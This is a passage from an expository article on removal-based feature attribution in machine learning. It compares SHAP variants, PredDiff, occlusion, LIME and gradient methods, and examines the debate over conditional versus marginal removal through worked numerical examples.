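SHAP and PredDiff also differ in only one choice, the summary. Both start from the same four predictions: 0.5 with no features, 1 with *x*₁, 0.9 with *x*₂ and 1 with both. PredDiff removes one feature from the full input. Removing *x*₁ lowers the prediction by only 0.1 because *x*₂ remains and predicts *x*₁, and removing *x*₂ doesn't change the prediction. SHAP averages these effects with the effects of adding each feature first, which are 0.5 for *x*₁ and 0.4 for *x*₂.

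The score of 0.2 for the unused feature therefore depends on two choices. It would be 0 with marginal removal, or with conditional removal of one feature at a time. The drawback of removing one at a time is that if the two features always agreed, PredDiff would score both 0, whereas SHAP would give each 0.25.

Comparing SHAP with LossSHAP isolates the effect of the model behavior choice. SHAP's scores at (1, 1) are the same whatever the true label is, whereas LossSHAP's are positive if the label is 1 and negative if it is 0. An engineer who wants to know why the model made a mistake can use LossSHAP's negative scores to find the features that contributed to the mistake. With SHAP, the engineer would have to compare the sign of each score with the label by hand.

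Occlusion and PredDiff remove features differently, which in this example changes the score of *x*₁ by a factor of ten. Occlusion measures how much the output changes when *x*₁ is set to zero, while PredDiff measures how much knowing *x*₁ changes the output expected from the other feature alone. At the input (0, 0), occlusion gives *x*₁ a score of 0 because *x*₁ is already zero, but PredDiff gives it −0.1. In a photograph, we expect PredDiff to give a small score to a single pixel that its neighbors predict well, even if painting that pixel black would change the output.

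Meaningful Perturbations and Extremal Perturbations both blur parts of an image and track the probability of a class. Meaningful Perturbations uses a "removal game", searching for a small region whose loss ruins the prediction. Extremal Perturbations, a later extension, replaces this with a "preservation game", searching for a region of fixed size that preserves the prediction.

Any one of the three tests can raise the hospital's alarm, so the removal game selects all three (with a small penalty), while the preservation game selects only one. If the alarm instead required all three tests, removing any one would stop it, so the removal game would select one and the preservation game would select all three. A small highlighted region can therefore mean that the region is sufficient for the prediction or that it is necessary, depending on the method.

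### What the names conceal

A method's name often leaves one of its choices open. The most important case is SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional removal and suggested marginal removal as a practical approximation. By 2021, according to Covert and colleagues, marginal removal was the default in SHAP's software. Fumagalli and colleagues use separate names for the variants, which give quite different scores for *f* = *x*₁ at (1, 1):

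| Variant | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Observational SHAP (conditional removal) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Interventional SHAP (marginal removal) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline SHAP, with zeros | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline SHAP, with ones | 0 | 0 |

If a study reports "SHAP values" without naming the variant, readers cannot tell whether a feature the model ignores could have received credit. SAGE has the same problem. Fumagalli and colleagues note that it uses conditional removal in theory and marginal removal in practice.

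TreeSHAP is harder to place. Covert and colleagues put its removal rule in its own category, while Fumagalli and colleagues group it with conditional removal. TreeSHAP gives the same scores as interventional SHAP for one of the two trees described earlier, and the same scores as observational SHAP for the other.

LIME's removal rule depends on the type of data, as the table shows, so the same software gives different kinds of explanation for photographs and patient records. The original paper on Meaningful Perturbations proposed replacing pixels with a constant, random noise or a blur. The table lists only the blur, which the paper recommended.

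The sources sometimes disagree about a method. Gevaert and Saeys list CXPlain as explaining the model's output for one input, while Covert and colleagues list it as explaining the loss. CXPlain's formula supports Covert and colleagues, because it subtracts the loss with all the features from the loss without one of them, and both losses require the true label.

Even methods that make the same three choices can produce different explanations. L2X and REAL-X both train a surrogate, compare its prediction with the original model's, and look for a small subset of features that reproduces the original prediction. But L2X trains its surrogate on subsets that depend on the complete input, so the choice of subset can reveal the hidden values. REAL-X avoids this by training on subsets that don't depend on the input.

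L2X and REAL-X also share the label "high-value subset", even though L2X fixes the number of features and REAL-X doesn't. REAL-X can train on the true labels instead of the model's predictions, which would make it more like INVASE.

### Objectives and approximations

Covert and colleagues classify each method by its objective, the quantity it would compute with unlimited time. Most papers instead describe a procedure fast enough to use, so fitting a method into the table sometimes requires restating it as an objective.

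For Shapley Effects, the rewriting is exact. The original method measures how much of the variance in the model's output a set of features explains. If we use conditional removal and squared error, this equals a constant minus the average loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(F(X_S)\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[(F(X_S) - f(X))^2\big].$$

In the two-feature example, the output is *x*₁, which has variance 0.25. From *x*₂ alone, the prediction is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, so its variance is 0.16. The average squared error is 0.09, and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The constant 0.25 is the same for every subset, so it does not affect the Shapley values, which are 0.17 for *x*₁ and 0.08 for *x*₂.

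Minimal image representation fits the three choices only under a looser interpretation. It divides an image into segments and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the probability of the class the least, until the classifier gets the image wrong. Covert and colleagues treat this as a search for the smallest subset of segments that keeps the probability above a threshold. But the search is greedy, choosing the best next step without looking further ahead, so it can miss the smallest subset.

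Suppose a picture has three segments and the threshold is 0.8:

| Segments kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| B and C | 0.94 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.90 |
| A | 0.85 |
| B, or C | 0.30 |

The procedure first removes A, because this lowers the probability by only 0.01. It then has to keep both B and C, since either one alone gives 0.30. But the smallest sufficient subset is A alone, so a user who took the result as the solution to the stated objective would wrongly conclude that the classifier needs two segments.

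For other image methods, the classification leaves out steps that greatly affect the result. Meaningful Perturbations starts from a coarse mask, penalizes ragged edges and shifts the image slightly at random during the search. This prevents solutions that fool the classifier without showing anything meaningful. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are key to producing visually compelling explanations, but their formula for the method includes only the probability and the size of the region. The Masking Model's original objective has four settings the user must choose, and the version in the table omits a logarithm and an exponent.

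After computing its scores, CXPlain divides each one by their total so that it can train a network to predict them. This works if every score is positive, but Covert and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what to do with negative ones. For example, scores of −0.3 and 0.2 add up to −0.1, so dividing by the total gives 3 and −2, which makes the harmful feature appear helpful and vice versa.

One way to tell whether a method approximates another or has a different objective is to ask whether the two would agree with unlimited computation. KernelSHAP and a method that samples random orders would agree if they used the same set function. Shapley Net Effects and SPVIM have the same objective for linear models, but SPVIM can estimate it from far fewer subsets. Marginal removal, by contrast, doesn't converge to conditional removal as the number of replacement rows grows. In the two-feature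 example, it still gives *x*₂ a score of 0 rather than 0.2. It approximates conditional removal only if the features are close to independent or the model barely depends on the relationship between them.

### Splitting the prediction into parts

Two later frameworks describe removal by how it splits a prediction into parts. The idea comes from functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), a statistical technique that writes a function as a sum with one part for each set of features. The part for a set *S* is what those features contribute together beyond the contributions of smaller sets:

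$$f_S(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} F(x_T).$$

For two features, the shared part is the prediction from both, minus the prediction from each one alone, plus the prediction from neither. For *f* = *x*₁ at (1, 1), the parts are:

| Set of features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ together | 0 | −0.4 |
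| Total | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, the shared part is −0.4 because the two features mostly carry the same information. The formula *f* = *x*₁ contains no interaction, so this part comes entirely from the data. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same effect for any linear model of two correlated, normally distributed features. An interaction found with conditional removal may therefore reflect the model, the data or both.

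Their framework then asks how much of the shared parts a feature should receive. They distinguish three answers:

- **Pure effect:** the feature receives only its own part, which is the include-one score.
- **Partial effect:** it also receives an equal share of each part it belongs to, which is the Shapley value.
- **Full effect:** it receives all of every part it belongs to, which is the remove-one score.

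With conditional removal, the pure effect of *x*₁ is 0.5, the partial effect (the SHAP score) is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the full effect (the PredDiff score) is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The three summaries are equal when there are no shared parts, so a large gap between them is a sign of interactions.

Fumagalli and colleagues found such gaps in a model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly because it interacted with latitude and longitude. They also examined a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. It had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense because "but" can reverse a negative opinion only if the sentence contains one.

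The framework also scores pairs and larger groups of features, which solves a problem with the alarm example. A blood test has a Shapley value of 1/3 whether any one test is enough or all three are necessary. The interaction between two of the tests is different in the two models:

| Interaction between two tests | Any one test is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | −1 | 0 |
| Partial | −1/2 | 1/2 |
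| Full | 0 | 1 |

A negative interaction means that the tests are substitutes, and a positive one means that they work together. The pure interaction misses the positive case because two tests can't raise the alarm without the third. The full interaction misses the negative case because the third test raises the alarm by itself. The partial interaction, here the Shapley interaction index, detects both, but it requires the values of all the subsets, while the other two need only four values for each pair.

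This framework includes some methods that Covert and colleagues' framework does not, such as partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Fixing one feature and averaging over all the others is marginal removal, so the height of the curve above the average prediction is a pure effect.

It is narrower in other ways. It has three removal rules (baseline, marginal and conditional) and mentions retraining only as a possible extension. It covers three behaviors: a single prediction, the variance of the predictions and the loss over a dataset. It therefore leaves out the loss on a single example, which LossSHAP explains. It also does not cover methods that select a subset of features, and Fumagalli and colleagues say it covers LIME only partly.

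### Summaries as weighted sums

Gevaert and Saeys also start from a decomposition, but they allow any removal rule that meets their conditions. They show that every valid way of splitting a function into a sum of such parts corresponds to a way of removing features. The choice of removal rule then becomes a choice of decomposition, and the summary becomes a list of constants:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D} \alpha_S^i\, u(S).$$

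For occlusion, the constant is 1 for the full set, −1 for the set without feature *i*, and 0 for all other sets. The main result is that, under mild conditions, a behavior, a decomposition and these constants completely determine any removal-based attribution method. The method is then a game-theoretic value for some cooperative game, even if its inventors didn't design it as one. Game theory requires the empty set to have value 0, but a model's average prediction usually isn't 0, so the game may need a constant shift.

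Any list of constants gives a summary that satisfies the linearity axiom. If features that contribute nothing must also score 0, the sum has to consist of marginal contributions. RISE fails this requirement, as the room number's score of 7/8 showed. Two further axioms make the sum a weighted average of marginal contributions. The scores then add up to the total only if the weights come from averaging over orders in which the features can join, and they treat all features alike only if the weights depend only on the size of the subset. The Shapley value is the only summary that meets both conditions.

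Asymmetric Shapley values meet only the first. They average over some feature orders but not all, such as just those in which causes come before their effects. If *x*₁ always comes first in the two-feature example, conditional removal gives it a score of 0.5 and *x*₂ a score of 0. Ordinary SHAP with marginal removal gives the same scores, so we can't always work out a method's choices from its scores. Covert and colleagues mention that this kind of restriction on the orders, which changes the summary, can solve a problem caused by the removal rule.

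Gevaert and Saeys object that axioms about games can be poor guides to how a method treats a model. For example, SHAP with conditional removal satisfies the dummy axiom yet gives 0.2 to a feature that the model never uses, because the axiom applies to the set function rather than the model. Gevaert and Saeys therefore define "functional axioms", or guarantees about the model, and derive conditions on the decomposition and the constants that are sufficient for each guarantee. In the example, marginal removal gives *x*₂ no part of the prediction, so any summary built from marginal contributions will give it a score of 0.

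The framework's precision limits it to methods that produce scores, which excludes the eight selection methods in the table. It also cannot fully describe every scoring method, because its constants are fixed. Gevaert and Saeys include LIME and WeightedSHAP, but the constants describe LIME only without its usual penalty and WeightedSHAP only after it has chosen its weights. LIME's penalty sets small scores to exactly zero, which no weighted sum with fixed constants can do in general, and WeightedSHAP picks new weights for each input.

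The framework extends to interactions, which Covert and colleagues did not include. It also covers newer methods, such as a version of the Banzhaf value for decision trees.

### How close gradients come to removal

Gradient methods do not remove features, because all the features remain present while one changes slightly. One of the simplest, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input.

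Gradient methods are still connected to baseline removal through what Deng and colleagues (2024) call Taylor interactions. A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of terms such as 3*x*₁ or 5*x*₁²*x*₂, where each *x* measures a feature's distance from the baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the terms containing exactly the features in *S* add up to the part *f_S* that baseline removal gives. Gradient methods and baseline removal therefore divide up the same terms, but by different rules.

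For example, the model *f* = *x*₁²*x*₂ has a single term. At the input (2, 3), with a baseline of zeros, the prediction is 12:

| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 12 | 12 |
| Baseline SHAP | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 4 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 12 |

Occlusion gives each feature the whole term, because setting either one to zero eliminates it. SHAP splits the term equally. Integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the powers, so *x*₁ gets two thirds. Gradient × input multiplies the term by each feature's power, so *x*₁ gets twice the prediction.

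No summary of the baseline predictions can produce the integrated gradients scores. At the same input, the model 2*x*₁*x*₂ also predicts 12 with both features and 0 if either is missing, so its set function is identical. Yet integrated gradients now gives each feature 6. The power of *x*₁ affects the gradient but not the predictions from subsets, so any summary of those predictions gives both models the same scores.

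If no feature appears with a power above 1, integrated gradients matches baseline SHAP, and gradient × input matches occlusion with the same baseline.

The connection also requires the Taylor series to equal the model at the input being explained, which isn't true of every network. Many neural networks use a function that returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For example, max(0, *x* − 1) is flat around a baseline of 0, so every term in its Taylor series there is 0, but the function returns 1 at *x* = 2.

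Methods that pass credit backwards through a network, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fit the three choices less directly. Fumagalli and colleagues apply the analysis to each layer separately, so a score for a whole network can combine many divisions of credit. For example, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, calculates baseline Shapley values within each layer, but its final scores are not necessarily the Shapley values of the complete network.

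### Changing a value to change the decision

Counterfactual examples are also outside these frameworks, even though they involve changing the input and rerunning the model. They describe a change that would flip the decision, as when a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved them with an income of $45,000 instead of $40,000. The result is a new input rather than a score for each feature or a selected subset of features.

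The method also has to know the value it changes, as LIME's rule for tables does, and a subset function does not allow this.

The two kinds of explanation can differ on which features matter. Suppose the bank approves a loan if income plus savings is at least $50,000, and an applicant has an income of $40,000 and savings of $5,000. With a baseline of zeros, removing either feature leaves the application rejected, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. A counterfactual example shows that the bank would approve the loan if either amount were $5,000 higher.

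## The argument that only conditional removal is correct

A subset function's output doesn't depend on the values of the removed features, but every model has many subset functions. For *f* = *x*₁ with only *x*₂ = 1 available, the rules described so far return values ranging from 0 to 1. Covert and colleagues argue that once we know how the features vary together, only the value from conditional removal is consistent with the laws of probability.

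### Four premises and a proof

The argument has four premises:

1. A model's output estimates the label's distribution given the whole input. A classifier estimates the probability of each class, and a regression model estimates the label's expected value.
2. A prediction from fewer features should estimate the same thing given only those features.
3. All these estimates should obey the laws of probability under a single distribution *q* of the features.
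4. That distribution should be the one that produced the data.

Minimizing common loss functions such as cross-entropy and squared error moves a model toward estimating these quantities, so most models at least approximately satisfy the argument's assumption.

Covert and colleagues call a subset function consistent with *q* if its estimates satisfy two laws of probability. When events can't happen together, the probability that one or another of them happens must equal the sum of their probabilities. The probability of *A* given *B* must equal the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*.

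Suppose the hospital's model gives a diabetes risk of 30% to smokers over 60 and 10% to nonsmokers over 60. If a quarter of patients over 60 smoke, the risk for a patient over 60 whose smoking status is unknown has to be 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. Marginal removal instead uses the share of smokers among patients of all ages. If that share is 40%, it gives 18%, which contradicts the model's estimates for the two groups.

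The proof for classifiers generalizes this calculation:

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y, x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

The first step splits the probability of the label *y* into one part for each combination of missing values. The second step applies the rule for conditional probabilities. The third uses the extension condition, under which the estimate from a complete input is the model's output. The result is the average of *f* over the missing values, weighted by their probability given the kept ones, which is conditional removal under *q*.

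Covert and colleagues also check that the order of removal makes no difference. Removing glucose and then age gives the same prediction as removing both at once.

A regression model returns only an expected value, so the proof for regression assumes that each prediction is the mean of some distribution of the label. The same steps apply to those distributions, and averaging over *y* at the end gives the same formula.

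A consistent subset function keeps the model's errors. In the two-feature example, suppose again that the label matches *x*₁ in 80% of cases, so the model *f* = *x*₁ is overconfident. Given only *x*₂ = 1, the consistent prediction is 0.9, but the true probability that the label is 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the subset function is overconfident too.

### What the other rules assume

The proof works for any distribution *q*, so we can ask which distribution each of the other removal rules is consistent with. Covert and colleagues give these answers:

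| Removal rule | Distribution it is consistent with |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The data's |
| Generated content, surrogate model, training with missing features, separate models | The data's, if the trained models are optimal |
| Marginal | The data's, if the features are independent |
| Product of marginals | One with the data's distribution for each feature, but with independent features |
| Uniform | One with independent features, each spread evenly over its range |
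| Zeros or the user's baseline | One that puts all the probability on the baseline |
| Averaging inside a tree, extended pixels | None |
| Blur, LIME's rule for tables | None, because these are not subset functions |

The condition about optimal models is hard to meet. For instance, separate models match conditional removal only if the full model is also optimal. INVASE and L2X may fail to match it even with perfect training, because their choice of which features to hide can reveal the hidden values.

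Two entries in the table need a closer look. Covert and colleagues don't work through them, but the arithmetic is short.

The entry for marginal removal doesn't say what happens when the features depend on each other. Take the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ and the usual data, in which the features agree 90% of the time. Marginal removal predicts 0.45 with no features, 0.5 from *x*₁ = 1 alone and 0.5 from *x*₂ = 1 alone. We can try to find a distribution *q* that fits all three numbers:

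- The model returns 1 only for the input (1, 1), so a prediction of 0.45 with no features means that (1, 1) has a probability of 0.45.
- A prediction of 0.5 from *x*₁ = 1 means that half of the cases with *x*₁ = 1 also have *x*₂ = 1. The input (1, 0) must therefore be as likely as (1, 1), at 0.45.
- By the same reasoning, (0, 1) must also have a probability of 0.45.

These three probabilities add up to 1.35, so no such distribution exists. Marginal removal, the default in much of SHAP's software, can therefore be inconsistent with every distribution, as can averaging inside a tree.

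The cruder product of marginals passes the same test. It predicts 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which fits a distribution that gives each of the four inputs a probability of 0.25. A rule can thus be perfectly consistent and still assume a distribution that is far from the data. (If the model is a sum of functions of single features, marginal removal and the product of marginals give the same predictions, so the problem doesn't arise.)

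The entry for baselines has a different problem. With a baseline of zeros, the assumed distribution puts all its probability on the input (0, 0). Predicting from *x*₁ = 1 then requires conditioning on an event with probability zero. The formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero, so any prediction is compatible with the distribution.

We could try to avoid this by giving other inputs a tiny probability *ε*. If each feature is independently 1 with probability *ε*, then *x*₂ is almost certainly 0 even when *x*₁ = 1, so the prediction for *x*₁*x*₂ is close to 0, as baseline removal requires. But if both features are 1 with probability *ε* and otherwise both 0, then *x*₁ = 1 implies *x*₂ = 1 and the prediction is 1. Both distributions approach the same constant distribution as *ε* shrinks, so the constant distribution alone doesn't justify baseline removal. We also have to assume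 that the features are independent, as Covert and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the six behaviors measure under conditional removal

Conditional removal also allows an interpretation of the tracked behaviors in terms of information. For a classifier with cross-entropy as its loss, Covert and colleagues derive the following meanings, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the subset:

| Behavior | What it measures | Needs an optimal model? |
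|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Probability of the class given the kept features | Yes |
| Negative loss on one example | Pointwise mutual information between the kept features and the label | Yes |
| Averaged over possible labels | Minus the divergence between the label's distribution given all the features and given the kept ones | Yes |
| Averaged over the dataset | Mutual information between the kept features and the label | Yes |
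| Against the model's own output | Minus the divergence between the full output and the partial output | No |
| Against its own output, over the dataset | Mutual information between the kept features and a label drawn from the model's output | No |

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more likely the label becomes once we know the features. Mutual information is its average over all cases.

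The last two behaviors don't need an optimal model because they describe the model's output rather than the real label. If the model is optimal, they also describe the real label.

In the two-feature example, the label matches *x*₁ in 80% of cases, so an optimal model returns 0.8 when *x*₁ = 1 and 0.2 when *x*₁ = 0. Its loss over the dataset falls by 0.28 bits given *x*₁ and by 0.17 bits given *x*₂ alone, which is how much information each feature carries about the label. The overconfident model *f* = *x*₁ instead has infinite cross-entropy loss given *x*₁, because it assigns zero probability to labels that occur 20% of the time. Given *x*₂ alone, its loss improves by only 0.02 bits. Neither result measures how much the features reveal about the label. We can still measure how much they reveal about the model's output, which is 1 bit for *x*₁ and 0.53 bits for *x*₂.

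The results are weaker for regression. With squared error and an optimal model, the loss over a dataset measures how much of the label's variance the kept features explain. Converting this to bits requires assuming normal distributions. For the loss against the model's own output on a single input, the corresponding divergence is infinite. Covert and colleagues call that result "somewhat contrived" and consider it safer to interpret the regression losses as squared distances and variances.

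These interpretations are useful to someone who wants to know how much information a feature carries. They add little support to the argument for conditional removal, because both assume that a prediction from fewer features is an estimate of the label.

### Norm theory and the downhill rule

Covert and colleagues also look for support in psychology. According to Kahneman and Miller's 1986 norm theory, people judge whether an outcome is normal by recalling or imagining similar cases, holding some facts fixed and letting others vary. For example, someone might judge a loan decision by thinking of other applicants with the same income. The fixed facts correspond to the kept features and the varying facts to the removed ones, so this way of judging resembles averaging over the removed features' possible values.

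Covert and colleagues point out that norm theory doesn't determine which cases people should imagine. It fits marginal and uniform removal as well as it fits conditional removal.

They therefore turn to the downhill rule, from a 1982 study by Kahneman and Tversky of how people mentally undo a bad event. People tend to replace a surprising part of the story with a more ordinary one, and rarely do the reverse. If a driver had an accident after taking an unusual route home, people imagine the driver taking the usual route instead.

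Conditional removal behaves similarly because it weights each alternative value by its likelihood given the other features. For example, if *f* = *x*₁ and the input is (1, 0), hiding *x*₁ lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.1, because *x*₁ is usually 0 when *x*₂ = 0. At (1, 1), hiding *x*₁ lowers the prediction only to 0.9, because *x*₁ is usually 1 when *x*₂ = 1. Marginal removal lowers it to 0.5 in both cases.

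This is only an analogy. The downhill rule describes which facts people change when they assign blame, but that doesn't show that an explanation should average over values in the same way. Covert and colleagues also say their review of the psychology was "far from comprehensive".

A more direct test is to ask people which explanations they understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated the product of marginals as the clearest of the Shapley variants. (The paper calls this variant "joint-marginal", although it draws every missing feature separately.) That rule ignores how plausible a combination of values is, so the result counts against the psychological case for conditional removal. But an explanation can be clear without being accurate, so the result doesn't settle which rule is correct.

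### Removal as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues had already reached the opposite conclusion in 2019. For them, removal is an intervention on the program's inputs, and setting some of the inputs leaves the others with their usual joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here *Y* is the program's output, not the real outcome. The right-hand side is marginal removal. It requires no causal knowledge except that the inputs determine the output.

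Critics' main objection to conditional removal is that it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For *f* = *x*₁ at the input (1, 1), marginal removal gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ Shapley scores of 0.5 and 0, while conditional removal gives them 0.3 and 0.2, even though changing *x*₂ can never change the output.

Janzing and colleagues therefore consider marginal removal the correct definition of SHAP, not just an approximation to it. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately.

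They also compared the two rules experimentally, using linear models. One experiment used 10,299 smartphone sensor recordings of people's movements. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four sensor features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random recording. They took the correct score to be the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean, *αᵢ*(*xᵢ* − E[*Xᵢ*]). The marginal scores were closer to this than the conditional ones.

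However, this standard is also the exact formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal removal could therefore differ from it only through estimation error, while conditional removal estimates a different quantity. The experiment shows that the software computes marginal scores accurately, but not that they are the right scores.

The causal argument also depends on whether we intervene on the inputs to a program or on features of the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* intervenes on the real features. Its scores match marginal scores if two features have a common cause, and conditional scores if the features influence each other in a cycle. So readers who accept that removal is an intervention can still disagree about how to perform it.

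### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. Marginal scores are true to the model because they show which inputs it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they also reflect how the features relate to each other. Lundberg and Lee coauthored both this paper and *Explaining by Removing*.

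An example shows how correlation changes conditional scores. The model is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, conditional and marginal removal both give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of *ρ*, we calculate conditional scores of 2 + *ρ*/2 and 3 − *ρ*/2 for them, while their marginal scores stay at 2 and 3. At a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores are 2.4 and 2.6, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

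Chen and colleagues then trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal scores gave BMI no importance, while conditional scores gave it some and reduced the importance of the other features. Conditional scores might therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model relies indirectly on race or sex after its developers removed that feature. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor could also look for such substitutes by directly checking which features correlate with the removed one.

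Their example in favor of marginal removal is a bank that explains its decisions to rejected applicants. They trained a logistic regression model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten of the top features to their means, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

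This result was also nearly inevitable, because a logistic regression model is linear in log-odds, so a feature's marginal score exactly equals the fall in log-odds when that feature is set to its mean. The test also changes one number at a time in the bank's program, but a real applicant who increases their income may also reduce their debts.

In their case for conditional removal, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with leukemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a kind of linear model that gives most features a weight of zero. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at every position in the list.

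Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, so it can drop a gene that matters and keep a correlated one that doesn't. Conditional scores give some of the credit to the dropped gene. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, because they care about the disease rather than which genes one model kept.

Chen and colleagues also computed marginal scores for an Elastic Net model, which spreads weight across correlated features during training. These scores spread credit across correlated features too, so a biologist may be able to get a similar benefit by changing the model instead of the removal rule.

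### The premises in dispute

Janzing and colleagues can accept that a model estimates a label and that probabilities must add up, but they reject the premise that a prediction from fewer features must also estimate the label. They treat such a prediction as the average output of a program when someone has set some of its inputs. These averages need not form a coherent set of forecasts, so the impossible total of 1.35 is not an objection to their position.

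Covert and colleagues reject the requirement that an unused feature must score zero. The score of 0.2 for *x*₂ correctly reflects that someone who knows *x*₂ can better predict the model's output. They call this nonzero score a "potentially undesirable property" and concede that other removal rules may be preferable for users who want to understand how the model calculates its predictions. Their argument thus supports conditional removal as the only consistent choice if we want to know what the available features imply about the label, according to the model and the data, but not as the correct choice for every purpose.

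One can also accept the laws of probability and still give unused features a score of zero. The product of marginals does this because the features are independent under its assumed distribution, so *x*₂ carries no information about *x*₁. Someone who takes this position rejects only the premise that the distribution should match the data.

The usual objection to marginal removal is that it creates unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey trace this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who defended conditional removal for risk management because marginal removal tests the model at points that never occur in real data. In the two-feature example with *x*₂ = 1, marginal removal gives half the weight to the input (0, 1), which makes up only 5% of the data.

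An extreme case makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the two features always agree, so the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur. The models *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₂ then make identical predictions for every possible case. Their Shapley values at (1, 1) are:

| Model | Marginal scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Conditional scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
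| *x*₁*x*₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Marginal scores differ between the three models because computing them involves running the models on impossible inputs, while conditional scores are the same for all three. An engineer who worries that one of two sensors might fail needs to know which sensor the model reads, and can't learn this from conditional scores. A doctor who wants to know what the two measurements reveal about a patient doesn't need to tell the models apart. The training data also contained no examples of (0, 1), so the model's output there may be an accident of training, and marginal scores depend on that output.

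Conditional removal also has a practical disadvantage, because we have to estimate the conditional distribution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that Shapley values calculated with conditional expectations are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no two patients in a table have the same glucose reading, or the same value for any other feature. If we condition only on exact matches, any one feature identifies the patient's row and therefore the full prediction. Every feature then gets the same Shapley value, including features the model ignores. Better estimators avoid this by using similar rows or by assuming a form for the distribution, but the scores then depend on those choices too.

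### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version "has become standard" and leaves marginal scores aside. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default. An analyst who reads the research and then runs the software with its default settings may therefore get marginal scores when they expected conditional ones.

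*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* studies a conditional version of SAGE. It accepts that marginal removal has a principled causal interpretation but argues that it can exaggerate the importance of correlated features. It also notes that two packages for conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. Such guarantees matter because some of a conditional score may come from error in the estimated distribution.

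*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) finds faults in both rules. The paper concerns models that decide whether a Windows program is malicious by examining its file without running it. It proves that if the groups of features depend on each other, marginal removal tests the model on combinations that don't follow the distribution of real files. It also proves three results about conditional removal, which the model *f* = *x*₁ can illustrate:

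- **Dilution:** adding redundant features divides the score of the feature the model uses. With nine exact copies of *x*₁, its score at an input of all ones falls from 0.5 to 0.05.
- **Credit for proxies:** an unused feature gets a nonzero score if it carries information about a used one, as *x*₂ does.
- **Unstable signs:** an unused feature's score can change sign between datasets. If the two features agreed in only 10% of cases instead of 90%, the score of *x*₂ at (1, 1) would be −0.2 instead of 0.2.

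A defender of conditional removal would expect all three effects, since the scores are supposed to describe the data as well as the model. But these effects are a serious problem for a security analyst who wants to know which part of a file triggered an alarm, because the scores could change with the dataset even if the model and the file stayed the same.

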